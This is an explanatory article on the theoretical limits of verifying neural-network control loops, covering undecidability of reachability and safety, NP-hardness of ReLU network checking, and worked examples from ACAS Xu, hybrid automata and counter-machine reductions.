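# Why safety verification of neural-network controllers is undecidable, and why checking a ReLU network is NP-hard

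## What is being verified, and what do "undecidable" and "NP-hard" mean here?

Safety verification of a neural-network controller means proving that the machine it steers can never enter a forbidden state, such as a collision, from any possible starting state. Test runs cannot prove this, because each one covers a single starting state and there are usually infinitely many. Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence about untested cases because, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Reluplex* (2017), slight changes to an input can make a network react in unexpected and incorrect ways.

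Two results from theoretical computer science limit every method of proof. Whether the machine and its controller together are safe is undecidable in general, so no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. A smaller question, about the network alone, is whether all inputs from a given region produce outputs in a given region. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, this question is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known algorithm stays fast on all cases as the networks grow.

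### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant and the component that steers it the controller. They form a closed loop because the controller reads the plant's state and the plant responds to the controller's command. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, built a model of such a loop that is general enough to cover a real aircraft system.

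In their model the plant's state at time t is a list of real numbers s(t), for instance positions and speeds. It changes continuously according to a differential equation

s'(t) = f(t, s(t), u(t)),

where s' is the rate of change and u(t) is the current command. The function f must be continuous in time and command. It must also be uniformly Lipschitz in the state, meaning that the rates of change at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those states. Under these conditions a starting state and a sequence of commands allow exactly one future. There is no randomness anywhere in the model.

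The controller runs once per period of length T. At time jT it receives a sample of the state, s(jT), and it has until (j+1)T to compute a command. That command takes effect at (j+1)T and stays constant until (j+2)T, so the sample it is based on is one period old when the command starts and two periods old when it ends. All commands come from a finite list.

Each run of the controller has three steps. A pre-processing step converts the plant's state into the network's inputs, the network computes its outputs, and a post-processing step converts those outputs into one command from the list. If the controller holds several networks, the previous command determines which one runs next.

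### The aircraft example

The running example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It reads the position and motion of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft, the ownship, to carry on or to turn. The original design looks up its advice in tables that take over 2 GB, too much for older onboard computers. A later design replaces the tables with small neural networks that take about 3 MB in total. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Clavière and colleagues assume that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, which leaves five networks.

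| Part of the model | Value for ACAS Xu in Clavière and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Plant state | relative position (two numbers), relative heading, speed of each aircraft |
| Speeds | ownship 700 ft/s, intruder 600 ft/s, both constant |
| Commands | turn rates of 0, 1.5, −1.5, 3 and −3 degrees per second |
| Period T | 1 s |
| Networks | five, each with 6 hidden layers of 50 units |
| Starting states | intruder on a circle of radius 8,000 ft around the ownship, heading inward |
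| Forbidden states | distance below 500 ft |
| Horizon | 20 s |

Each network outputs five scores, one per turn rate, and the post-processing step selects the turn rate with the lowest score. The horizon is the length of time over which safety must hold. It is set to 20 seconds, an estimate of how long an encounter lasts based on the speeds and the sensor range. The intruder flies straight and does not try to avoid a collision.

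If the ownship does not turn, a head-on intruder closes at 1,300 ft/s and covers the 7,500 ft from the edge of sensor range to the collision circle in under six seconds. Only five commands from the networks can take effect before then.

### ReLU networks, pre-conditions and post-conditions

A ReLU network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, then adds the products and a constant called the bias to get a number z. It outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network is named after this unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Units in the last layer output z itself.

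Clavière and colleagues give a tiny example with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. For the input (1, 2) it runs as follows:

- first hidden unit: −1·1 + 4·2 + 5 = 12, which is positive, so the unit outputs 12
- second hidden unit: 3·1 − 8·2 + 6 = −7, which is negative, so the unit outputs 0
- output: −0.5·12 + 1·0 + 2 = −4

When the first hidden unit is on and the second is off, the network computes 0.5·x₁ − 2·x₂ − 0.5, which is an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant). If either unit switches, a different formula applies.

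Verifying a network means checking that every input in one region, the pre-condition, gives an output in another region, the post-condition. For the tiny network, let the pre-condition be that x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ is between 1 and 2, and let the post-condition be that the output is at most 0. With this network's weights, raising x₁ never lowers the output and raising x₂ never raises it, so the output is largest at (1, 1). There the hidden values are 8 and 1 and the output is −1, so the post-condition holds. If the post-condition were "at most −2", it would fail at (1, 1), and that one input would be enough to disprove it.

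Katz and colleagues checked properties of this form on 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks. One property is that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Another is that it never gives that advice when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

Such properties describe one pass through one network. They do not by themselves rule out a collision ten seconds later, after ten passes and ten changes of course. Engineers also cannot write down enough of these properties to be sure the system is safe. Clavière and colleagues argue that nobody can state the full intended behaviour of most networks, because it is specified only by a set of example data. They therefore verify the whole loop.

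### Safety is the negation of reachability

A state is reachable if the loop can get to it from some allowed starting state. Clavière and colleagues define the loop as safe if no state reachable within the horizon is forbidden.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, use a simpler model in which time moves in steps. Let N be the network and P the plant's update rule. One trip round the loop takes a state x to C(x) = P(x, N(x)), and k trips take it to Cᵏ(x). The reachability problem asks:

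Is there a starting state x₀ in the allowed set, and a number of steps k, such that Cᵏ(x₀) lies in the target set?

If the target is the set of forbidden states, a "yes" means that the loop is unsafe. A "no" means that for every allowed x₀ and every k, the state Cᵏ(x₀) lies outside the forbidden set, which is the definition of safety. Any algorithm that answers one question therefore answers the other, with "yes" and "no" swapped.

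One bad trajectory proves a loop unsafe. Proving it safe takes an argument about all trajectories, and a search that merely fails to find a bad one doesn't provide that. An important difference between the two models is that k may be any whole number in Schilling and Zimmermann's problem, while the ACAS Xu model stops after 20 seconds.

### Decidable, undecidable, semi-decidable

A decision problem is a kind of input together with a yes-or-no question about it. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) states its problems in this form. For example, given a list of addresses, the distances between them and a mileage budget, can a courier visit every address and return to the start within the budget? An instance is one particular input, here a specific list with its distances and budget. An algorithm decides the problem if it stops with the correct answer on every instance.

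A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly, however much time and memory it is given. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever finish. The answer is easy to find for many programs, but no algorithm can find it for all of them.

The halting problem is still semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run forever on a "no". The algorithm runs the program and answers "yes" if the program halts. A program that hasn't halted yet might still halt later, so running it longer can't confirm a "no".

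If algorithms could confirm both the "yes" and the "no" answers, running the two side by side would decide the problem. So when a problem is undecidable but semi-decidable, no algorithm can confirm all of its "no" answers. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability is undecidable for neural-network loops, and semi-decidable for a class of plants that includes some simple models of cruise control. For that class, a search that runs long enough will find every failure, but no algorithm can confirm every safe loop.

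Proofs of this kind use reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Suppose a school must fit its exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two at once. The school can draw a dot for each exam and a line between any two exams that share a pupil. A timetable exists exactly when the dots can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The school can therefore use any program that solves colouring problems. This also means that colouring is at least as hard as timetabling, which is the fact that hardness proofs use. Schilling and Zimmermann translate the halting problem for a very simple kind of program into reachability for a neural-network loop. A perfect reachability checker would then solve the halting problem too, so no such checker exists.

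### NP, coNP and NP-hard

Checking a single pass through a ReLU network is decidable. Bollig shows this by translating the question into linear arithmetic over the real numbers, for which a decision algorithm exists. The difficulty here is the running time.

Complexity theorists count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its worst-case running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the decision problems that have such an algorithm. The class NP contains the decision problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Given 300 names, a computer has only 44,850 pairs to look up, but Fortnow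 writes that nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a group than trying every group of 300.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. If the problem also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete. The courier's question is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for all courier rounds would give fast algorithms for exam timetables, groups of mutual friends of any size, and everything else in NP.

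The class coNP is like NP, except that the "no" answers are the ones with short evidence. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes an example, a record-breaking tour of Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places with a length of 855,597 units, which anyone with the data could check by adding up the distances. Whether every round trip is at least that long is a coNP question, since a single shorter trip would prove the answer "no". Proving that the answer is "yes" took another fourteen months. The full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

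Network checking has the same asymmetry. Whether some input in the pre-condition violates the post-condition is a question in NP, with the violating input as evidence. Katz and colleagues gave a proof that this question is NP-complete, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) later repaired flaws in both halves of the proof, membership in NP and NP-hardness. An engineer wants to know the opposite, whether all inputs in the pre-condition satisfy the post-condition, and that question is strictly speaking coNP-complete. Researchers often call it NP-hard because a fast algorithm for either question would give a fast algorithm for the other.

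NP-hard does not mean provably slow. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, so a fast algorithm for all these problems may exist, although most researchers doubt it. NP-hard doesn't mean "needs exponential time" either. One NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether n on/off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three switches. Many papers used to assume the exponential time hypothesis, that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the hypothesis false, and the proof checker Lean verified the result, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. Aaronson (2026) puts the new algorithm's running time at roughly exp(n/√log n). That is a little less than exponential but still far more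 than any polynomial, so the NP-hardness results still hold. The algorithm is also unlikely to make verification tools faster soon. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the standard method for solving such problems in practice.

### All instances, or one controller?

"Undecidable" and "NP-hard" describe a problem across all its instances, not a single controller. A fixed aircraft with a fixed set of networks is either safe or unsafe, so of two programs that just print "safe" or "unsafe", one is correct. An algorithm for this single case therefore trivially exists, and the difficulty is finding out which program it is. People may well manage that through ingenuity, luck or a great deal of computing, as they did for the Swedish travelling-salesman tour.

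Undecidability and NP-hardness don't rule out proofs about particular systems. Katz and colleagues warn that their solver performs poorly in the worst case because the problem is NP-complete, but they report that it proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Clavière and colleagues call their safety problem undecidable, but they prove the ACAS Xu loop safe for most of its starting states.

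### The claim in three parts

Clavière and colleagues explain why their safety problem is difficult with three statements:

1. If the plant is nonlinear, safety is undecidable, whatever the controller.
2. The function that a ReLU network computes is non-monotonic, non-convex and highly nonlinear, which makes it very difficult to analyse over a continuum of inputs.
3. Checking pre-conditions and post-conditions on a ReLU network is NP-hard.

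They cite earlier work for undecidability and NP-hardness rather than proving either result. Their statement about the shape of ReLU functions describes what makes the analysis awkward and is not a theorem. The tiny network helps show what they mean. It happens to be monotonic, meaning each input moves the output in only one direction, so checking a single corner of the box was enough. In a larger network, raising an input can increase the output in one place and decrease it in another, so the worst case may be anywhere inside the region.

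The undecidability statement is the broadest of the three because it depends only on the plant. If it is right, the general problem would remain undecidable even if a two-line rule replaced all five ACAS Xu networks.

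## Does a nonlinear plant alone make safety undecidable?

With an unbounded horizon, no single algorithm can decide safety for every nonlinear plant. But it is too strong to say that safety is undecidable for each nonlinear plant, whatever the controller. The trajectories of the nonlinear plant x' = −x³, for example, all move towards zero without turning back, so it is easy to tell which intervals a trajectory will cross. The papers that people usually cite for the result about all nonlinear plants prove a different result.

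### Switching between constant rates

The usual citations concern hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes and some real-valued variables, which change continuously within each mode. When a condition on the variables holds, the automaton can jump to another mode and reset some of the variables. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis et al., 1995) gives the example of a water tank. The water level rises by 1 inch per second while the pump is on and falls by 2 inches per second while it is off. A monitor sends a stop signal when the level rises to 10 inches and a start signal when it falls to 5. The pump responds two seconds after each signal, so the level stays between 1 and 12 inches.

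Alur and colleagues study systems in which every variable changes at a constant rate in each mode, as in the tank. They prove that reachability is undecidable even if all variables are clocks and the clocks run at only two different speeds. Their proof uses the clocks to simulate a two-counter machine, a program with two whole-number counters that it can raise by one, lower by one and test for zero. The halting problem for such programs is undecidable.

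A clock reading of 1/2ⁿ stands for the counter value n. Adding one to the counter means halving the reading, which takes one unit of time and a clock that runs at double speed:

1. At time i the clock x shows 1/2ⁿ. It reaches 1 at time i + 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and at that moment the automaton resets another ordinary clock, z.
2. At some later moment before time i + 1, which the rules leave open, the automaton resets x and the fast clock together.
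3. At time i + 1 the automaton continues only if z and the fast clock agree. By then z shows 1/2ⁿ. The fast clock shows the same only if its reset came exactly 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ earlier, and in that case x now shows 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

Runs with a badly timed reset get stuck. The automaton can therefore reach the mode that stands for "halted" only if the program halts.

*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) locates the boundary more exactly. Reachability is decidable if the automaton never compares two variables and assigns a variable a new value whenever its rate changes. It becomes undecidable if even one variable may keep its value when its rate changes. Ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, are enough to make it undecidable, even if every variable is bounded. The counters can still grow without limit because larger counts are encoded as smaller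 fractions.

The undecidability comes from switching, combined with a variable that keeps its value across the switch, and doesn't require curved trajectories. These theorems show that the safety of a control loop can be undecidable even with a very simple plant. They don't support the claim that safety is undecidable whatever the controller, because without the switching program the variables grow at constant rates.

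Bournez and Campagnolo (2009), in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, report a case closer to a plant on its own. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli divided space into regions and gave each region its own constant velocity. Such a system can run any program in three dimensions, but reachability is decidable in two dimensions. However, the velocity jumps at the border between two regions, which the Lipschitz condition in the model of Clavière and colleagues forbids.

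### Linear plants without switching

A single linear rule is much easier to analyse. *On the Complexity of the Orbit Problem* (Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2013) states the basic question: given a square matrix A and vectors x and y, all with rational entries, is there a whole number n such that Aⁿx = y? This is the reachability problem for a plant that moves from x to Ax at each step, with a single starting point and a single target point. It remained open for over ten years, until Ravi Kannan and Richard Lipton found a polynomial-time algorithm in 1980.

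In *the orbit problem* (2009), Lipton recalls that the difficulty was knowing when to stop. The obvious method computes Ax, A²x, A³x and so on until y appears, but the sequence might move far away from y and still reach it many steps later. An algorithm therefore needs a proof that after a certain point the sequence will never reach y.

*Reachability in linear dynamical systems* (Hainry, 2008) proves that point-to-point reachability is decidable for continuous-time systems X' = AX with rational coefficients. Its undecidability results are for polynomial systems.

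A simple case shows how Hainry's proof works. Suppose two coordinates grow independently, in proportion to exp(λ₁t) and exp(λ₂t). The first coordinate gets from x₁ to y₁ at only one time, t = ln(y₁/x₁)/λ₁. The second coordinate gets from x₂ to y₂ at the same moment only if

(y₁/x₁)^(λ₂/λ₁) = y₂/x₂.

Computing decimals cannot confirm such an equation, since two numbers can agree for a million digits and then differ. Hainry instead uses the Gelfond–Schneider theorem, which is about algebraic numbers (roots of nonzero polynomials with rational coefficients). By this theorem, raising an algebraic number other than 0 or 1 to an irrational algebraic power never gives an algebraic number. All the quantities in the equation are algebraic, so if λ₂/λ₁ is irrational, the equation fails except in the trivial case y₁ = x₁. If λ₂/λ₁ is rational, the equation can be checked exactly.

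Safety is harder because it concerns regions. If the target is a hyperplane, meaning a flat surface such as x₁ = 0, the orbit problem becomes the Skolem problem, as Weisstein notes on the MathWorld site. Karimov, Kelmendi and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Reachability in Linear Dynamical Systems*, study the general version, which has a region of starting points and a region as its target. According to Karimov and colleagues, algorithms were known at the time only for low dimensions:

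| Question about repeating a linear map | Decidable up to dimension |
|---|---|
| Does some point of one region ever reach another region? | 3 |
| Does the orbit of a point ever hit a hyperplane? (Skolem) | 4 |
| Does the orbit of a point always stay on one side of a hyperplane? (Positivity) | 5 |

In higher dimensions these questions were open, meaning that nobody had proved them decidable or undecidable. For continuous time, with a controller that may choose its inputs, *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020) gives some decidability results that depend on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory.

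A linear plant can still lead to an undecidable problem if the controller can choose its commands from an awkwardly shaped set. In *On the decidability of reachability in linear time-invariant systems*, Fijalkow, Ouaknine and colleagues ask whether some sequence of commands can drive a linear plant from one given state to another. They prove that this is undecidable when the commands must come from a finite collection of points, lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

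### How a smooth plant can run a program

Showing that nonlinearity alone can cause undecidability requires a smooth plant with no modes or resets. In *Computability with Polynomial Differential Equations*, Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu (2008) construct such a plant for every Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a finite list of internal states and an endless tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, and a fixed table determines which symbol it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next.

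The first step is to write the machine's whole configuration as a point in space. Graça and colleagues use ten symbols, the digits 0 to 9, with 0 for a blank. Suppose the tape reads 3 7 5 2 1, the machine is at the 5, and its state is number 4. The 5 and the digits to its right give 125, with the 5 in the units place. The digits to its left give 37, with the 7 in the units place, so the point is (125, 37, 4). If the machine now writes an 8, moves right and enters state 2, the new point is (12, 378, 2).

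The next step is to write a formula that computes the new point from the old one. The symbol under the machine's head is the last digit of the first number, and a function with period 10, built from sines and cosines, can extract that digit. The machine's table has finitely many entries, so a polynomial can match all of them. Moving along the tape means multiplying or dividing by ten. The resulting formula extends the machine's rule from whole numbers to all real numbers.

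A continuous system will never land exactly on whole numbers, so the formula must also stop errors from building up. Graça and colleagues use the function

σ(x) = x − 0.2 sin(2πx),

which pulls numbers towards the nearest whole number. It sends 3.2 to about 3.01, for example. Errors in the direction of movement need extra care, because the formula multiplies the direction by the tape numbers, which can be enormous. Graça and colleagues therefore compute the direction more precisely as the tape numbers grow. With these corrections, a small error in the starting point and a small new error at every step never add up to a wrong configuration, however long the machine runs.

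The formula so far makes jumps, one per step, while a plant moves continuously. A plant that simply moved towards f(x), the next configuration, would change x on the way and so lose track of where it was going. The solution, from work by Michael Branicky in 1995, is to keep two copies of the configuration and update them in turn. Bournez and Campagnolo give the equations for a single number:

y₁' = c · (f(r(y₂)) − y₁)³ · θ(sin 2πt)

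y₂' = c · (r(y₁) − y₂)³ · θ(−sin 2πt)

Here r is a smooth function that rounds any number close to a whole number to that whole number, c is a large constant, and θ is a smooth function that is zero for negative inputs and positive for positive ones.

Suppose f(n) = 2n and both copies start at 1. During the first half of the first time unit, sin 2πt is positive, so y₂ stays at 1 and y₁ moves close to f(1) = 2. During the second half, y₁ stays where it is and y₂ moves close to 2. The cycle then repeats, so both copies are near 4 after two time units and near 8 after three.

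This construction arguably still relies on switching, since θ turns each equation off completely for half of the time, and Bournez and Campagnolo call it essentially hybrid. Graça and colleagues avoid this by replacing θ with an analytic function, meaning one given by a power series around every point. Such a function can't be zero throughout an interval unless it is zero everywhere, so the resting copy always drifts a little, but the drift is small enough for σ to correct.

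The equations now contain sines, cosines and arctangents. Extra variables can replace all of them with polynomials. For x' = sin x, let u = sin x and v = cos x. By the chain rule the system becomes

x' = u, u' = uv, v' = −u²,

which is polynomial and gives the same x, as long as u and v start at the right values. An arctangent takes a variable for itself and one for 1/(1 + x²).

For any Turing machine, this produces a polynomial system whose state after j time units is close to the machine's configuration after j steps. The target is an open region around the number assigned to the halting state. If that number is the highest, the plant can't pass through the region on its way between two other states. The plant then reaches the target if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that decides reachability would solve the halting problem.

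Hainry also derives undecidability for a target that is an exact hyperplane or a single point. Both proofs are a few lines long and treat the simulation as exact, although it is only guaranteed to be close. Moving the hyperplane to halfway between two state numbers repairs the first proof. The second would need more argument, so the version with an open region is more reliable.

### Which nonlinear plants does this cover?

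The construction justifies the words "whatever the controller" rather trivially, because the plant can run the program by itself, regardless of the controller's output.

Polynomials of degree two or more usually violate the Lipschitz condition in the model of Clavière and colleagues, because their slopes are unbounded. A plant with such dynamics can even go to infinity in finite time, as x' = x² does at time 1 if it starts at 1. *Boundedness of the domain of definition is undecidable for polynomial ODEs* (Graça, Buescu and Campagnolo, 2007) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a polynomial system's solution exists for only a bounded time.

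We can remove the mismatch by slowing the plant down. We treat time as one more coordinate of the state s and divide the right-hand side of every equation by (1 + |s|²)ᵏ. The plant then follows the same path at a lower speed, and for large enough k it satisfies the Lipschitz condition. It still reaches the halting region in finite time if and only if the machine halts. Safety over an unbounded horizon is therefore undecidable even for smooth plants of the kind that Clavière and colleagues allow. This result does not cover their problem, which stops at a fixed time.

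The construction also needs unbounded space. A tape with n symbols becomes a number with up to n digits, so the plant must be able to travel distances of about 10ⁿ, whereas the intruders relevant to ACAS Xu are at most 8,000 feet away. Bournez and Campagnolo mention a conjecture by Cristopher Moore that no analytic map on a closed and bounded region of finite dimension can simulate a Turing machine through a reasonable encoding. If Moore is right, this kind of proof can't work for analytic plants that stay within a bounded region.

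Simulating a Turing machine takes few dimensions, though. Graça and Zhong (2021) show in *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations can robustly simulate Turing machines* that two dimensions are enough for a differential equation and one is enough for a discrete-time map.

Clavière and colleagues name ACAS Xu as an example of a nonlinear plant for which safety is undecidable, but the proofs do not show this. A proof of undecidability for one class of plants also covers any larger class, but not a smaller one. The polynomial plants that simulate Turing machines are very different from two aircraft flying at constant speed. Between two commands, each aircraft follows a straight line or a circular arc, both of which have simple formulas. The difficulty of verifying the ACAS Xu loop probably comes more from the repeated switching of commands, as in hybrid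 automata, than from the curved motion of the plant.

### Korda's theorem on stability

In 1976 the mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked a related question about the Lyapunov stability of polynomial plants, and it was answered in September 2026. A resting point is Lyapunov stable if the plant stays as close to it as one likes, for all time, provided it starts close enough.

Stability is easy to check in one dimension. The plants x' = −x³, x' = x³ and x' = x² all stay at zero if they start there. The first is stable at zero, but the other two are not, because a small positive x grows. Engineers usually test stability with a linear approximation, but here the approximation is x' = 0 in all three cases, so this test doesn't show which are stable. With more variables, the higher-order terms can interact in complicated ways. Arnold conjectured that for polynomials of sufficiently high degree and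 dimension, no algorithm can always decide whether such a plant is stable.

Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proves that Arnold was right. A polynomial vector field is the right-hand side of a system of polynomial differential equations. Previously, undecidability was known only for systems that included non-polynomial functions. For cubic polynomial fields, Ahmadi and Parrilo had shown that deciding asymptotic stability, which also requires the plant to return to the resting point, is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it remains hard even if all the numbers in the input are small.

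Korda takes a program U whose halting problem is undecidable and constructs, for each input n, a polynomial field Fₙ such that

U halts on input n if and only if the origin is stable for Y' = Fₙ(Y).

The construction adds a supervising program that runs U for one step, restarts it and allows two steps, then restarts it and allows three, and so on. The restarts eventually end if U halts and continue forever if it doesn't. A polynomial plant simulates this program with an oscillator and two copies of its state. The direction of the vector Y encodes the state, and each restart lengthens the vector, by a factor of about 7.4 in a run that starts cleanly. Endless restarts can therefore carry the plant away from the origin however close it starts, while finitely many restarts multiply its distance from the origin by a bounded factor.

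Stability is hard to handle because it concerns every starting point near the origin, and most of those points don't encode a proper configuration. Graça and colleagues only have to follow runs that start near a proper configuration. In Korda's construction, the vector grows only at a restart, and each restart deletes the old state, loads n and allows more steps than before. If U halts after T steps, it has enough steps to finish after at most T + 1 restarts, whatever the starting point encoded.

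The two copies may also start arbitrarily far apart, so Korda makes one copy approach the other at a rate proportional to the cube of the distance d between them. Under d' = −γd³, 1/d² grows at the constant rate 2γ, so after time t the distance is at most 1/√(2γt), however large it was at the start.

The smallest dimension for which Korda proves undecidability is five. Some of the results apply to homogeneous fields, in which every term has the same total degree:

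| Dimension | Homogeneous polynomial fields | All polynomial fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | decidable | decidable |
| 2 | decidable | open |
| 3 and 4 | open | open |
| 5 | undecidable | undecidable |

Arnold suspected that undecidability might begin at dimension three and was less certain about two. Korda also proves that global asymptotic stability, where the plant returns to its resting point from every starting state, is undecidable for polynomial fields in general. A Lean formalization covers the main theorem, which is that the problem is undecidable for some fixed dimension and degree. The results for particular dimensions have conventional proofs. Korda obtained the results with ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and takes no intellectual credit for them.

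### Stability and safety

Neither stability nor safety implies the other. The plant x' = −x is stable at zero, but it is unsafe if it starts at 10 and the states between 4 and 5 are forbidden. The plant x' = x is unstable at zero, but it is safe if it starts between 1 and 2 and only negative states are forbidden.

Korda shows that a homogeneous field of the kind used in the proof is stable exactly when, for some number C, no trajectory ever gets more than C times as far from the origin as it started. Checking a particular C is a safety question, because it asks whether the plant can start at distance 1 from the origin and reach a distance greater than C. If an algorithm could answer all these questions, it could try C = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which would make stability semi-decidable.

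That would not contradict Korda's theorem, so stability could be undecidable even if each of these safety questions were decidable. The proof that safety is undecidable for polynomial plants has to come from the simulation by Graça and colleagues, in which the plant enters the forbidden region if the simulated program halts.

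## Can the neural network make safety undecidable when the plant is trivial?

Yes, the network can run the program itself. In the smooth constructions above, the plant ran it and the controller did nothing useful. Schilling and Zimmermann instead use a plant that only copies the controller's command into its state, so P(x, u) = u. Each step of the loop then applies the network once, taking x to N(x). They prove that reachability is undecidable for these loops, so safety over an unbounded horizon is undecidable too.

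A ReLU network on its own has no memory and finishes after a fixed number of operations. The loop removes both limits, because the state carries each result into the next pass and the number of passes is unlimited. If a single pass can carry out one step of any program, the loop can run the whole program. A plant that copies its command is linear, whereas Clavière and colleagues attribute undecidability to nonlinear plants.

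### One program step per pass

The programs in the proof are two-counter machines, which Alur and colleagues also used for their clocks. The lines are numbered from 0 to k − 1, and the last line is STOP. Every other line contains one of three instructions:

- INC(i): add 1 to counter i and go to the next line
- DEC(i): subtract 1 from counter i, unless it is already 0, and go to the next line
- JZ(i, m): jump to line m if counter i is 0, and otherwise go to the next line

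Both counters, c₀ and c₁, start at 0, and the program starts at line 0. Here is a program with four lines:

- 0: INC(0)
- 1: DEC(0)
- 2: JZ(0, 0)
- 3: STOP

The program raises c₀ to 1, lowers it to 0, and goes back to the start because c₀ is 0, so it never halts. If line 1 were DEC(1), c₀ would still be 1 at line 2, and the program would go on to line 3 and halt.

The plant's state is (p, c₀, c₁), where p is the current line number. The network has to compute the next state from this one. The formulas below are a compact form of the network that Schilling and Zimmermann build.

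The network first has to find out which line is active. For each line l it computes

aₗ = ReLU(p − l + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − l) + ReLU(p − l − 1).

The graph of this function is a tent with its peak at p = l. The function is 1 when p = l and 0 at every other whole number. For example, when l = 1, p = 1 gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, p = 2 gives 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, and p = 3 gives 3 − 4 + 1 = 0.

The value a then works as a switch for the instruction on that line:

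| Operation | Formula | Line active (a = 1) | Line inactive (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | c + a | c + 1 | c |
| Subtract one | ReLU(c − a) | c − 1, or 0 if c = 0 | c |
| Test for zero | ReLU(a − c) | 1 if c = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 |

An active line normally raises p by 1. If the line is JZ(i, m) and its zero test gives 1, the network also adds m − l − 1, which takes p to m. For the four-line program this gives

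p' = p + a₀ + a₁ + a₂ − 3·ReLU(a₂ − c₀)

c₀' = ReLU(c₀ + a₀ − a₁)

c₁' = c₁.

The factor −3 is m − l − 1 with m = 0 and l = 2. No term corresponds to line 3, so a state with p = 3 never changes. The altered program, with DEC(1) on line 1, has the same formula for p', but c₀' = c₀ + a₀ and c₁' = ReLU(c₁ − a₁).

| Control step | (p, c₀, c₁) with DEC(0) | (p, c₀, c₁) with DEC(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
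| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |

The two runs diverge permanently at the third step. With DEC(0), the zero test gives ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, so p' = 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. With DEC(1), it gives ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, so p' = 3. If p = 3 is the forbidden region, the loop with DEC(0) is safe and the loop with DEC(1) is not, although their networks differ in only a few weights.

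The same construction works for every two-counter program. All the weights and starting values are whole numbers, so the state always consists of whole numbers. After t control steps, the state is the program's configuration after t steps. The loop therefore reaches p = k − 1 if and only if the program halts, which completes the reduction from the halting problem.

### The size of the network

Schilling and Zimmermann's own network contains a separate block of units for each of the k − 1 lines before STOP. All the blocks run at once, and each outputs a complete state. The blocks for inactive lines output the old state, so the sum of all the outputs contains k − 2 surplus copies of it, which the last layer subtracts.

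This network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers for every program. Only the number of units per layer grows with the program's length. The compact form adds up changes instead of copies and needs only two hidden layers. The first computes the ReLUs in the line tests, and the second computes those in the zero tests and the counters.

A single hidden layer is also enough if the state may have more dimensions. Schilling and Zimmermann place their six hidden layers side by side in one wide layer, and each control step moves the intermediate results on by one stage, so one step of the original system now takes seven. Meanwhile, the other stages compute meaningless numbers, which might fall in the target set by accident. To prevent this, seven extra coordinates cycle a single 1 among themselves, and a state counts as a target state only when the 1 is in the right position.

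Limiting the network's depth or its number of inputs and outputs therefore doesn't make unbounded safety decidable. *Reachability for neural-network control systems* (Schilling, 2023) reports that reachability with the same copying plant is also undecidable when the controller is a decision tree, which chooses a command through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state.

### Plants that do more than copy

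No real machine copies a command into its entire state, so one might hope that a more realistic plant would make the problem easier. For many linear plants it doesn't, because the network can cancel the plant's own behaviour. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where x⁺ is the next state and B is an invertible matrix. The controller can then output

u = B⁻¹(N(x) − Ax),

and the loop becomes x⁺ = N(x), exactly as with the copying plant. If the plant is x⁺ = 2x + u, for instance, the command u = N(x) − 2x does this. A ReLU network can compute such commands because it can pass any number z through a hidden layer as ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). So for every fixed plant of this kind with three state variables and rational coefficients, no algorithm can decide safety for all ReLU controllers.

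The argument works only if the controller can set every state variable directly in one step. Controllers in most vehicles can't do this, because a motor or rudder changes speed or heading first and position only later.

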